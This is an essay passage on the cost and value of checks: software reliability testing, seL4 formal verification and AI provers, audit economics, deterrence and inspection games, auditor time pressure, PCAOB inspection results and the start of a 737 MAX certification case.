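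Butler and Finelli of NASA then examined several ways to shorten the test. One was to fix each bug as it turns up, measure the improvement and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

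Testing faster than real time helps if the system normally receives inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try a new one every tenth of a second, testing would take only 1.3 years. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at the same speed would save no time. Testers also have to work out whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

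Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are unrelated, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Hardware engineers make a similar assumption about duplicate processors, with some justification, because separate casings and power supplies stop one fault from causing another. But programmers who never meet can still make the same mistake. In an experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

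A longer experiment would not settle the matter for the most reliable systems. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run the system for a century and would probably see no joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions fail independently, and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

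Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the NASA result, which concerns failure rates below one in ten million hours. A developer who can accept one failure in 10,000 hours needs about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which ten copies running in parallel can provide in four months.

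### Proving instead of testing

A mathematical proof avoids the sampling problem because it covers every input. One of the best-documented examples is the proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs on a computer can do) with about 8,700 lines of C code. The developers specified how the kernel should behave and proved that the code behaves that way. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took 20.5.

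| Proof work counted | Person-years | Divided by the 2.2 person-years for the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness proof, including general-purpose tools | 20.5 | 9.3 |
| Correctness proof, without those tools | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Correctness proof and later proofs, including security | 29 | 13 |
| Forecast for a similar new kernel | 6 | 2.7 |

The ratio depends a lot on whether the first project's costs include tools that later projects can reuse. But even in the forecast by the method's developers, checking costs almost three times as much as doing the work. The ratio is similar for small changes. Optimisations that took about a day to write took one person two or three days to verify.

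Almost all of this effort went into finding the proof. Checking it afterwards is easy for a computer, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, so the proof, like the factors of a large number, is much harder to find than to check. The developers put more than nine times as much effort into the proof as into the kernel, but anyone who doubts the proof can easily have a machine recheck it.

The proof of the seL4 kernel was good value. Before verification began in earnest, use by students and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code. The proof exposed another 144. According to the project's own website, no one has found a functional defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. In the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, so the verified code's clean record is probably not just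 due to a lack of scrutiny. Klein and colleagues put the combined cost of code and proof at $362 a line, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for a conventional security certification that provides less assurance. A rule of thumb is a weak basis for comparison, but a proof can evidently cost much more than the code and still be cheaper than other ways of gaining the same confidence.

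The proof leaves out about 340 lines of ARM assembly code and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It also assumes that the hardware works and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory directly. The separate proof that programs can't learn each other's secrets does not cover timing channels, where an attacker learns something from how long an operation takes. Developers have to check these things in other ways, such as testing and manual review.

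AI systems can now write some of these proofs. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that proved 51.67% of 660 important seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different selection of 340 theorems. But people had already stated the 660 theorems, and the model received relevant definitions and lemmas from the existing proof.

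Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, estimate what it would cost to prove seL4 with AI. The proof consists of about 70,000 separate goals, or 140,000 counting every goal in the project's history. At $12.60 each, the average for one existing AI prover, the total would be $0.9 million to $1.8 million. This might not save money. Klein and colleagues' figure of $362 a line implies that a person-year cost about $139,000, so the 11 person-years of proofs specific to seL4 cost about $1.5 million. The comparison is rough, because the 70,000 goals may include later proofs and wages have risen since. The AI estimate also leaves out the work of deciding what to prove, and the prover behind the $12.60 figure solves only 54% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. But the price is falling. Xu and colleagues' own system cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less than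 an agent from Amazon on problems that both could solve.

### What else raises the price

Delay, like rarity, can make checking expensive. If a manufacturer promises that a paint will protect steel bridges for 25 years, a buyer can't wait 25 years to find out. A laboratory can expose samples to salt and strong light for a few months, but then somebody has to show that a month in the laboratory corresponds to several years outdoors, and the best evidence for that comes from old bridges. The correspondence has to be shown again for every new type of paint.

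Scarce expertise limits the number of checks as well as raising their price. If only 20 people can do a certain check and each check takes one of them a month, they can do at most 240 a year. Higher fees will determine who gets those checks and may eventually attract more people into the field, but training takes years. One experienced engineer, working part-time over seven months, proved the largest optimisation in the verified version of seL4, which took about five person-months of work. Hiring four more engineers without that experience would probably not have made the work much faster.

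Faults are more expensive to find when somebody is hiding them on purpose, because that person can adapt to the method of checking. Nuclear inspectors compare the amount of material that should be in a plant (the opening stock plus deliveries minus shipments) with the amount that is there. A difference can come from measurement error, accidental loss or theft, and Avenhaus (1977), in *Material Accountability*, says the situation is harder when inspectors can't rule out deliberate diversion.

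Suppose a store has 1,000 drums, each holding 2 kg of material, and the operator wants to steal 10 kg. He could empty five drums. A cheap scale would reveal an empty drum, but inspectors would have to weigh 450 drums to have a 95% chance of picking an empty one. Or he could take 20 g from each of 500 drums. A random sample of five drums would then include a light one 97% of the time, but inspectors would need a much more precise instrument to notice that 1% was missing. Since they don't know which method he will choose, they have to pay for both the large sample and the precise instrument. They also have to keep their selection secret, because an operator who knows which drums they will weigh can steal from the others.

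Without an agreed standard, a checker can't be sure what counts as a fault. Two competent people may examine the same item and disagree, so part of the budget goes on second opinions and arguments. The party being checked can also dispute any bad result by challenging the standard used. A larger sample doesn't help, because people can disagree about every item in it. Writing a standard first would help, but one that is easy to apply may leave out what people care about most.

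### Moving the cost to the maker

The person who makes something can often make it easier to check. An employee who spends a few minutes attaching receipts to an expense claim may save the accountant an hour. Nuclear plants similarly measure and record the material that goes in and out, so inspectors can test those figures instead of watching everything that happens there.

The developers of seL4 designed their kernel with the proof in mind. They first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language that is easier to reason about than C, and this took 2 of the 2.2 person-years they spent developing the kernel. The prototype seems to have saved work overall, since a standard estimating tool gave a figure of 4 person-years for developing such a kernel in the ordinary way.

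Verification makes the kernel slower for its users. By a conservative estimate, an urgent signal from a device can wait up to 481 microseconds, which Klein and colleagues consider about ten times longer than necessary. They accepted the delay because shortening it would mean letting the kernel pause in the middle of complicated operations, and proving that it always resumes safely would be difficult and costly. The verified kernel also takes 227 processor cycles to pass a short message between programs, while the fastest unverified version takes 188. The developers see no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but such optimisations usually bring small gains and each one requires new proof work.

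If it costs a maker *M* to make a product easier to check, and this saves *s* on each of *k* checks, the change is worthwhile overall when *ks* is greater than *M*. This is much more likely for a proof that thousands of users can rely on than for one meant for a single customer. But the savings go to whoever pays for the checks. If that is somebody else, the maker has little reason to spend *M* unless customers or a regulator insist.

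## How much checking is worth paying for?

Customers and regulators who insist on a check need some idea of what it is worth. A simple rule is that nobody should pay more for a check than the loss they can expect it to avert. If a fault is present with probability *v*, the check finds it with probability *d*, and finding it in time prevents a loss *L*, then the check is worth up to

*v* × *d* × *L*.

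Suppose again that a £2 million audit checks a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £20 billion failure. If the audit would catch half of such failures in time, it is worth £10 million, five times its price. If it would catch only a tenth, it breaks even. If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000, even a perfect audit is worth no more than £2 million. In practice all of these values are a little lower, because fixing faults and investigating false alarms also costs money.

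An organisation that can choose how much to check should stop when spending another pound on checking would prevent less than a pound of loss. Shakun (1978), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Auditing*, applied this rule to company accounts. In one example, accounting errors lead a company to invest $44 million when the best amount is $40 million. The extra $4 million earns about one percentage point less than it costs to raise, so the company loses $40,000, and an audit that corrects the accounts is worth up to that amount. In another, a company believes it has earned $59 million when it has earned $53 million. It invests $6 million too much but loses only $9,000, because the extra investment earns almost as much as it costs. Correcting a large error may therefore be worth little if the decisions it leads to lose little money.

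Those examples count only the errors that the auditor corrects. Staff who expect an audit may also keep better accounts, so Shakun treats the auditor's corrections as a minimum estimate of the benefit. He suggests estimating the rest by comparing the corrections in a company's first audit with those in later ones. If the prospect of a check prevents most of the faults, the check will find little and still be worth its cost.

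### The chance of being caught and the size of the penalty

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) set out the standard economic analysis of deterrence. It assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from any other use of their time. For someone who is indifferent to risk, deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. An authority can therefore check less and keep the expected penalty the same by raising the fine.

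Suppose a city has 100,000 restaurants and each inspection costs £200.

| Share of restaurants inspected | Fine | Expected fine for a violator | Cost of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1,000 | £100 | £2 million |
| 1% | £10,000 | £100 | £200,000 |
| 0.1% | £100,000 | £100 | £20,000 |

By this arithmetic, the city could go further, to one inspection a year and a fine of £10 million. A fine costs society almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it, since the treasury gains what the offender loses. With prison, the prisoner loses and the public also has to pay for guards and buildings.

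Becker wanted to minimise the sum of three costs: the harm from offences (minus the offenders' gains), the cost of catching and convicting people, and the cost of punishing them. Preventing every offence would usually cost too much, so the best policy lets some offences happen and some offenders go unpunished.

Studies of seven serious crimes in the United States had found that raising the chance of conviction usually reduced crime more than raising the punishment by the same percentage. For people indifferent to risk, the two changes would have the same effect. Becker inferred that offenders like taking risks, in which case the cheapest policy is a moderate chance of a moderate penalty. He therefore did not conclude that real governments should check almost nobody. The finding could also arise because offenders give little weight to a punishment that is years away, which would have much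 the same implication for policy.

Severe penalties also appeal to governments that want to spend less on enforcement. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, English-speaking countries often punished criminals harshly but caught few of them. Becker suggests that this came from constant political pressure to save money on police and courts, while harsher sentences had no obvious cost. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when they find the penalty excessive, which further lowers the real chance of punishment.

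### Which reports to check

A checker can also save money by letting people report on themselves and checking only some of the reports. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out which reports to check.

Suppose an investor lends money to a shopkeeper who will have either £150 or £60 at the end of the year, and only the shopkeeper can see which. They agree that he will repay £100, or everything he has if he has less. Without any checks, he would always claim to have £60. The investor can check his books for £5, but she needs to do so only when he says he can't pay the full £100. He then can't gain by lying, and when he pays in full, a check wouldn't change what he owes. If one year in ten is bad, this costs her an average of 50p a year, compared with £5 for checking every year.

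This is roughly how ordinary debt works. The lender receives a fixed sum and investigates only if the borrower defaults. Insurance with an excess is similar, because the insurer doesn't examine losses too small to claim for.

Townsend then showed that checking bad reports at random can be better still. Suppose the shopkeeper forfeits everything if the investor catches him lying. In a good year, honesty leaves him with £50. A lie leaves him with £90 if she doesn't check and nothing if she does. If she checks a share *q* of his bad reports, lying stops being attractive once

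90 × (1 − *q*) is no more than 50,

which means that *q* must be at least 4/9, or about 44%. The average cost is then about 22p a year. A shopkeeper who dislikes risk would need even fewer checks, and Townsend notes that if the punishment is terrible enough, the share can be close to zero, which is Becker's conclusion again. He gives the timing of government bank audits and the selection of some American tax audits as real examples of random checking.

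The general rule is to check the claims that benefit the people making them. The shopkeeper's bad report deserves a check because it excuses him from paying. In safety, such claims are usually the reassuring ones, so "check the bad reports" can be misleading outside finance. When a food factory tests its own meat, for example, a clean report spares it further trouble. An inspector who visited only the factories that admitted to contamination would teach them to stop admitting it.

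### The inspection game

In Becker's analysis, the authority chooses how often to check and then keeps to that rate. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objected that drivers and the police respond to each other. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat rain as a fixed probability, because the decision does not affect the weather. A driver who treats the chance of a police check the same way commits what Tsebelis calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he saw a footprint.

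The simplest version of his argument is a game between one inspector and one firm. A firm that breaks a rule gains *b* if the inspector stays away and pays *F* if the inspector comes. An inspection costs *c*, and it averts a loss *L* if the firm is breaking the rule.

| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | Firm 0, inspector −*c* | Firm −*F*, inspector −*c* |
| Inspector stays away | Firm 0, inspector 0 | Firm +*b*, inspector −*L* |

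If the firm were certain to be inspected, it would comply. Inspections would then be a waste of money, so the inspector would stop, the firm would start to violate, and the inspector would start again. The only stable outcome is for the inspector to inspect at random and the firm to violate at random, each at a rate that gives the other no reason to change.

If the inspector visits with probability *p*, the firm expects (1 − *p*)*b* − *pF* from violating and nothing from complying. These are equal when

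*p* = *b* / (*b* + *F*).

If the firm violates with probability *v*, an inspection averts an expected loss of *vL* and costs *c*. These are equal when

*v* = *c* / *L*.

With *b* = 1, *F* = 9, *c* = 0.05 and *L* = 5, all in millions of pounds, the inspector visits 10% of the time and the firm violates 1% of the time.

| Change | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
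| Fine doubled to £18 million | 5.3% | 1% |
| Gain from violating doubled to £2 million | 18.2% | 1% |
| Cost of an inspection halved to £25,000 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Loss from a violation doubled to £10 million | 10% | 0.5% |

The fine does not appear in the formula for violations. Doubling it makes violations less attractive for a while, but then the inspector finds fewer of them and cuts back, until firms violate as often as before. Tsebelis shows that rewarding people for obeying the law also reduces inspections without reducing violations. Cheaper inspections do reduce violations, because the inspector is willing to make them even when the chance of finding anything is lower.

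A higher fine doesn't save money overall. At first the inspector spends an average of £5,000 per firm, and the violations that nobody catches do £45,000 of expected harm. After the fine doubles, inspections cost about £2,600 and the expected harm rises to about £47,400, so the total is still £50,000.

These results depend on the players' payoffs, and Weissing and Ostrom (1991) argued that Tsebelis's result holds in some cases but not in others. If the inspector keeps the fine, catching a violator is worth *L* + *F*, so the violation rate is *c*/(*L* + *F*), or 0.36% with the original numbers, and a higher fine reduces it. But an inspector who is paid from fines also has a reason to report violations that didn't happen.

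*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the prediction on 196 people in a computer laboratory in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and each of these had an inspector, who could pay to find out whether that person had stolen. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost the inspector 5 points and earned 10 if it exposed a thief. A caught thief's net loss was 1 point in 15 of the 30 rounds and 20 points in the other 15. Some groups started with the low penalty and others with the high one.

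According to the theory, people should have stolen half the time under both penalties, while inspections should have fallen from 83% under the lower penalty to 20% under the higher one. In fact, the higher penalty reduced both theft and inspections. Inspections fell less than the theory predicted, and the penalty affected theft more than inspections. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are less calculating than the theory assumes. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) also found that fines deterred violations, but their experiment used a version of the game in which standard theory predicts this.

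Inspectors may need more than 15 rounds to notice that crime has fallen and start inspecting less, so the Leipzig experiment is stronger evidence about the first months after a fine goes up than about the following decade. Of the studies outside the laboratory that Rauhut and Junker review, some find that harsher punishment reduces crime and others find no effect.

### An inspector who keeps a promise

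The inspector in the game can't make a believable promise to inspect at a set rate. If a law instead required inspections of slightly more than 10% of firms, chosen by public lottery regardless of what earlier inspections had found, violating would have a negative expected value, and a firm that calculates as the model assumes would always comply. The inspector would still spend about £5,000 per firm, but the £45,000 of expected harm would disappear. Doubling the fine would let the inspector cut the inspection rate almost in half with no extra violations, so Becker's trade-off between penalties and checks would apply again.

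Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes it as a natural fit for inspections. The promise is hard to keep because a successful inspector finds no violations. Each visit to a compliant firm costs £50,000 and averts no loss on the day, so the inspector always has a reason to skip the next one. If firms notice the skipped visits, the benefit of the promise is lost.

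The number of inspections remaining also matters. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) models an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. An inspector who commits to a random schedule can keep the other side honest, but only while inspections remain. An inspectorate would therefore do well to hold one visit back until the end of the year, or at least not to reveal that it has used them all.

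### Where the formulas fail

A fine can't be more than the firm is able to pay. A firm with £9 million can pay the fine in the example, so inspecting it 10% of the time is enough. If a firm could gain the same £1 million but owned only £250,000, the inspector would have to visit 80% of the time. The threat of losing a licence or going to prison may frighten its owners more, but some people have little to lose and others expect to be gone before anyone finds out. Big fines with few checks therefore work best for rich companies that intend to stay in business. Even then, a company that owns £4 billion can lose no more by causing £20 billion of damage than by causing £4 billion.

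The game assumes that an inspection comes in time to prevent the loss. If the harm is irreversible and an inspection can only establish blame afterwards, an inspector who weighs each visit on its own has no reason to make it. Such inspections can still deter, but only if the inspector has committed to them beforehand.

The formula is also unreliable when the possible loss is very large. If a violation would cost £50 billion and an inspection £50,000, the equilibrium violation rate is one in a million. As with flight control software, no realistic amount of experience could confirm a rate that low, and a single missed violation in the meantime could be disastrous. In such cases the inspection rate has to be based on an argument about what could go wrong rather than past experience.

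Inspectors also miss things. If an inspection catches a violation with probability *d*, the inspection rate becomes *b*/((*b* + *F*)*d*) and the violation rate becomes *c*/(*dL*). An inspector who catches half of the violations at the firms he visits has to visit 20% of the time instead of 10%, and firms violate 2% of the time instead of 1%. If *d* is below 10%, even inspecting every firm every time would not deter violations, because a violator would escape detection more than 90% of the time. Deterrence would then require a better check or a higher fine.

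False alarms make high fines dangerous. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) studied inspectors who announce their procedures in advance and may raise false alarms. They found that the inspected party will comply under reasonable assumptions, but honest firms can still suffer. Suppose an inspection exposes half of violators and wrongly condemns 5% of honest firms. Because honest firms can now be fined too, the inspection rate needed to deter violations rises to about 22%. Each honest firm then faces an expected £99,000 in undeserved fines per round, about nine times what the inspections cost. Risk-averse people would suffer more than this average suggests, and some might give up a useful business rather than face a small chance of ruin.

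### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

The best field evidence for announced audits comes from a randomised experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, which Olken (2007) describes in *Monitoring Corruption*. The government normally audited 4% of such projects. For one group, it raised the chance of an audit to 100% and told the villages beforehand.

Stolen money is hard to measure because thieves don't record it. Olken had engineers independently estimate the quantities of materials and labour used in each road and what these should have cost. He counted the difference between their estimate and the village's official accounts as missing money. The engineers' estimates may well be wrong for any one road, but this affects the comparison between audited and unaudited villages only if the errors differed between the two groups.

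The promise of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or around $800 on a road costing $10,000. Villages promised an audit had 0.96 more audits per project than the others, so on these figures an audit would pay for itself if it cost less than about $830. Olken concluded that the savings more than justified the actual audits. It is debatable whether a dollar kept in the road budget counts as a full dollar of benefit, since theft also enriches the thief. Becker argues that the value of stolen goods is still a fair first estimate of the cost to society, because thieves use time and equipment that could have produced something.

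Olken also tested a cheaper-looking alternative, getting more villagers involved in monitoring the projects. This reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, which mattered more because materials made up three-quarters of spending. A labourer who isn't paid knows it and has a strong reason to complain. If somebody delivers too little gravel, each villager loses only a little and would prefer that a neighbour complain. Olken suggests this free-rider problem as an explanation, though gravel is also harder to measure than one's own wages.

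### Should checks be compulsory?

The missing gravel illustrates on a small scale the main argument for compulsory checks. A company deciding whether to buy an audit compares the price with the losses it would bear itself. Suppose the £2 million audit would avert £10 million of expected loss, but only a tenth of that loss would fall on the company. The company won't buy the audit, because it would gain only £1 million. Other people would gain the remaining £9 million, but if there are 90,000 of them, each gains only £100, so nobody will organise a collection to pay for the audit. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and Becker treats crime as one of many examples.

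Opponents of compulsory audits can argue for making the company liable for all the harm it causes. It would then buy the audit willingly and have good reason to choose a good auditor instead of the cheapest one that satisfies the rule. This argument is strong for moderate losses that victims can trace, but much weaker for a £20 billion failure at a company that could pay £4 billion, or for harm that appears after the company has closed. Compulsory insurance would help in those cases, because an insurer with money at stake would want its own checks, but insurers also limit what they cover.

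Customers can stop paying for a service they find useless, but only the body that made a legal requirement can cancel it. According to the foreword to Shakun's study, laws and professional standards determine how much auditing takes place, so the people who use accounts have little chance to weigh its costs against its benefits. The foreword says those who set the requirements should do this weighing, but notes that attempts to measure the costs and benefits of regulation had not been notably successful. Supporters of compulsion can reply that voluntary demand is also a poor test of a check's value when most of the benefit goes to people who aren't buying it.

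Small firms complain that a rule that costs a big company little may put them out of business, because part of the cost of a check is fixed. The usual response is to exempt them. Checking a random tenth of them would be cheaper than checking them all, and the public could pay part of the cost, since it gets part of the benefit.

An exemption based on size makes sense only if small firms can do little harm. This is roughly true of false accounts, because investors in a small company have less to lose. But a laboratory with ten employees may work on a virus that could infect a whole country. A threshold based on possible harm would include the laboratory and leave out a large chain of bookshops. It would be harder to apply than one based on revenue, because revenue is stated in the accounts, while people can argue for years about how much harm is possible.

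The objection that checks slow down useful work is strongest when the work saves lives. Suppose a new medical device would save 120 lives a year, and a compulsory check would delay it by three months, leading to 30 more deaths. There is a 5% chance that the device has a fault that would kill 1,000 people before anyone withdrew it, so skipping the check would lead to 50 expected deaths. A check that catches 80% of such faults averts 40 expected deaths and is worth the delay, while one that catches half of them averts 25 and does more harm than good. Starting the check during development could remove most of the delay and make even the weaker check worthwhile, as long as the manufacturer doesn't then change the design.

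## What happens to checks when time or money runs short?

An organisation can decide that a check is worth paying for and still not get the whole check. Suppose a hospital gives an inspector five days to test its 200 fire doors, and by Thursday evening he has tested 90. He can ask for more time, which will annoy the hospital and delay the certificate, or he can finish on Friday in one of several ways.

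The inspector could take several shortcuts, listed here with the terms auditors and engineers would use. He could test only some of the remaining doors (a smaller sample), or tick off the top floor before completing every step there (premature sign-off). He could leave out a wing that is closed for repairs (a narrower scope), or copy results from the maintenance manager's log (reliance on the checked party's word). He could ask the hospital's own staff to test the rest (a *delegated check*, which an authority leaves to the checked party's own staff), or exempt the oldest doors because replacing them would be expensive (a waiver). Any of these may be sensible, but unless he records what he did, the hospital gets the same certificate as if he had tested all 200 doors.

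Small cuts made by different people can greatly weaken a check without anyone deciding to weaken it that much. Suppose a planner narrows the scope, a manager reduces the sample, a junior signs off a few steps early and a supervisor accepts some figures on trust. If each cut leaves the check 80% as likely to find a fault, and the effects are independent, all four together leave it 0.8^4, or 41%, as likely.

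### Why the check goes first

A check costs money now, while its benefit is usually to prevent a loss later. Suppose a test would delay a product by ten days, at a cost of £100,000 a day. The product has a 1 in 200 chance of having a fault that would cost £400 million, and the test would certainly find it. The test costs £1 million and averts an expected loss of £2 million, so the company should do it. But a manager who skips it saves £1 million this quarter and has a 99.5% chance of facing no loss as a result.

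A manager who skips 20 such tests has a 90% chance of never seeing a failure, and may reasonably, but wrongly, start to regard the test as a formality. By the sampling formula, it would take about 600 skipped tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 200, and hardly any manager launches that many products.

Checks also tend to come last, so delays in earlier work leave less time for them. If a project has 80 weeks for design and 20 for testing, and the launch date can't move, a ten-week overrun in design halves the time for testing.

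The loss from cutting checks can be hard to see, as it was at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the IRS had 17,517 people working in auditing and collections in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in the 2024 financial year. Revenue from audits fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion in the 2025 financial year. But total federal tax revenue rose by 4.2% to $5.3 trillion, and the $3.5 billion drop in audit revenue is less than 0.1% of that total. Some of that money may also arrive later, because audits can take years to finish. The savings on salaries appear in the budget straight away, and a politician could cite the rise in total revenue to argue that the cuts did no harm.

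The cuts were also uneven. The IRS opened 17% more audits of large corporations than in the previous year, but 26% fewer of people with incomes above $400,000 and 30% fewer of business partnerships.

### Auditors on a time budget

Company auditors usually work to a time budget, an allowance of hours for each part of the job. In *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, Raghunathan (1991) asked staff of the eight largest accounting firms of the time about signing off steps before completing them. They reported that this was not uncommon, though apparently not frequent. The main reasons they gave were a lack of time and a belief that the step was not essential. Senior staff seemed the most likely to do it, perhaps because they know which steps are useless or because they have to explain overruns.

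Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, found that dysfunctional behaviour by auditors became much more frequent as they came to see their budgets as nearly impossible to meet. An auditor with a slightly tight budget can work faster, but one with 40 hours for 60 hours of work has to leave something out. Clients' expectations about fees also influenced whether auditors thought their budgets were attainable. A discount like the 25 to 30% that one large company won by tendering its audit could make a tight budget impossible to meet if the auditor's hours fell by as much.

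More money would not remove all the pressure. In Kelly, Margheim and Pattison's *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure Versus Time Budget Pressure*, senior auditors reported facing deadline pressure more often than budget pressure over the previous year, and most found it more stressful. A higher fee can pay for extra staff, but the company must still publish its accounts by the same date, and new staff take time to learn about the client.

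Auditors can also respond by working the extra hours without recording them. *The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour*, a survey of staff at the four largest firms in Britain, treats this, like premature sign-off, as a sign of trouble. The client still gets the whole audit that year. But if an auditor works 60 hours and records 40, next year's budget will probably be 40 hours again, and next year's auditor may be less willing to work the extra hours unpaid.

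All these surveys rely on people's own accounts of behaviour that could get them into trouble, so they probably understate how common it is. They also can't show how many errors the missing steps would have found.

### Inspectors at the end of the day

Records of completed inspections avoid the problem of self-reporting. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) analysed thousands of food safety inspections and found that inspectors cited fewer violations with each successive visit of the day, and fewer when a visit was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time. Kitchens might be cleaner in the afternoon, which could explain part of the first pattern. The second is harder to explain that way, because an inspector's finishing time does not affect how clean a kitchen is.

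Inspectors also cite more violations after visiting somewhere with a bad or worsening record, according to *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), the journal version of the study. Two equally dirty restaurants can therefore get different results because of where the inspector went beforehand.

A better schedule may cost nothing, unlike most ways of improving a check. If inspectors find less as the day goes on, an inspectorate could visit the riskiest kitchens first and those with good records in the afternoon.

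### Fewer faults, or weaker inspections?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American public companies, reports the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. That share is the closest thing to an outside measure of premature sign-off, though it also includes honest mistakes. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) describes reviews of parts of more than 800 audits by 171 firms. Inspectors choose many of the audits because they look risky, so the rates are probably higher than for audits in general.

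| Year of inspection | Deficient audits, all inspected firms | Deficient audits, four largest firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | – | 8% |

The figures up to 2024 come from the PCAOB and Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025), and the last one comes from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). The rates rose during the pandemic and for some time afterwards. The PCAOB attributes the improvement in 2024 partly to more work in person, better training and closer supervision, all of which take up auditors' time. Smaller firms did much worse. Among firms that are outside the global networks and are inspected only every three years, 61% of the audits were deficient in 2024, although that figure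 was still an estimate.

The drop to 8% in 2025 is hard to interpret. Inspectors found 3 of 64 Ernst & Young audits deficient, compared with 18 of 64 a year earlier, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The firm credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own body, also sees real progress.

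CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is sceptical of the results. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The earlier trend would have given a rate of 14 to 17%. The post puts the odds of so large a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, a figure calculated by an AI model and checked by the post's author. The author suggests that the new board may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The final reports on the four firms are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date.

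A fall from 20% to 8% could mean that deficient audits became 60% rarer, that inspectors became 60% less likely to report them, or some mixture of the two. Calculating how unlikely the fall was to happen by chance does not show which explanation is right.

The evidence on whether PCAOB inspectors were lenient is mixed. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that they found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75%. They were evidently still finding faults, although that doesn't rule out leniency towards the largest firms. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a worsening at the big international networks, based on a 2025 survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions. This could suggest that the PCAOB was lenient, but offices in other countries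 may simply have had a worse year. A better test would be for a second team to inspect some of the same audits without knowing the first results.

The new board plans to concentrate on firms' quality control systems instead of individual audits. This could be a better use of inspectors, since one bad system can spoil hundreds of audits, but it would make future results hard to compare with those in the table. Even a 10% cut to the PCAOB's 2027 budget would save public companies less than 0.2% of their audit fees. The budget is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), about 1.9% of the $18.7 billion they paid their auditors in 2025.

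### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, a program that pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not stop it in time. The most detailed official account of how this design passed its checks is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after receiving about 600,000 pages of records. It strongly criticizes both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Both suggested that the certification had followed the rules, and the committee took this as a sign that the rules were inadequate.

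The FAA delegates much of its checking to Boeing employees called authorized representatives, who are paid by Boeing but are supposed to act for the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

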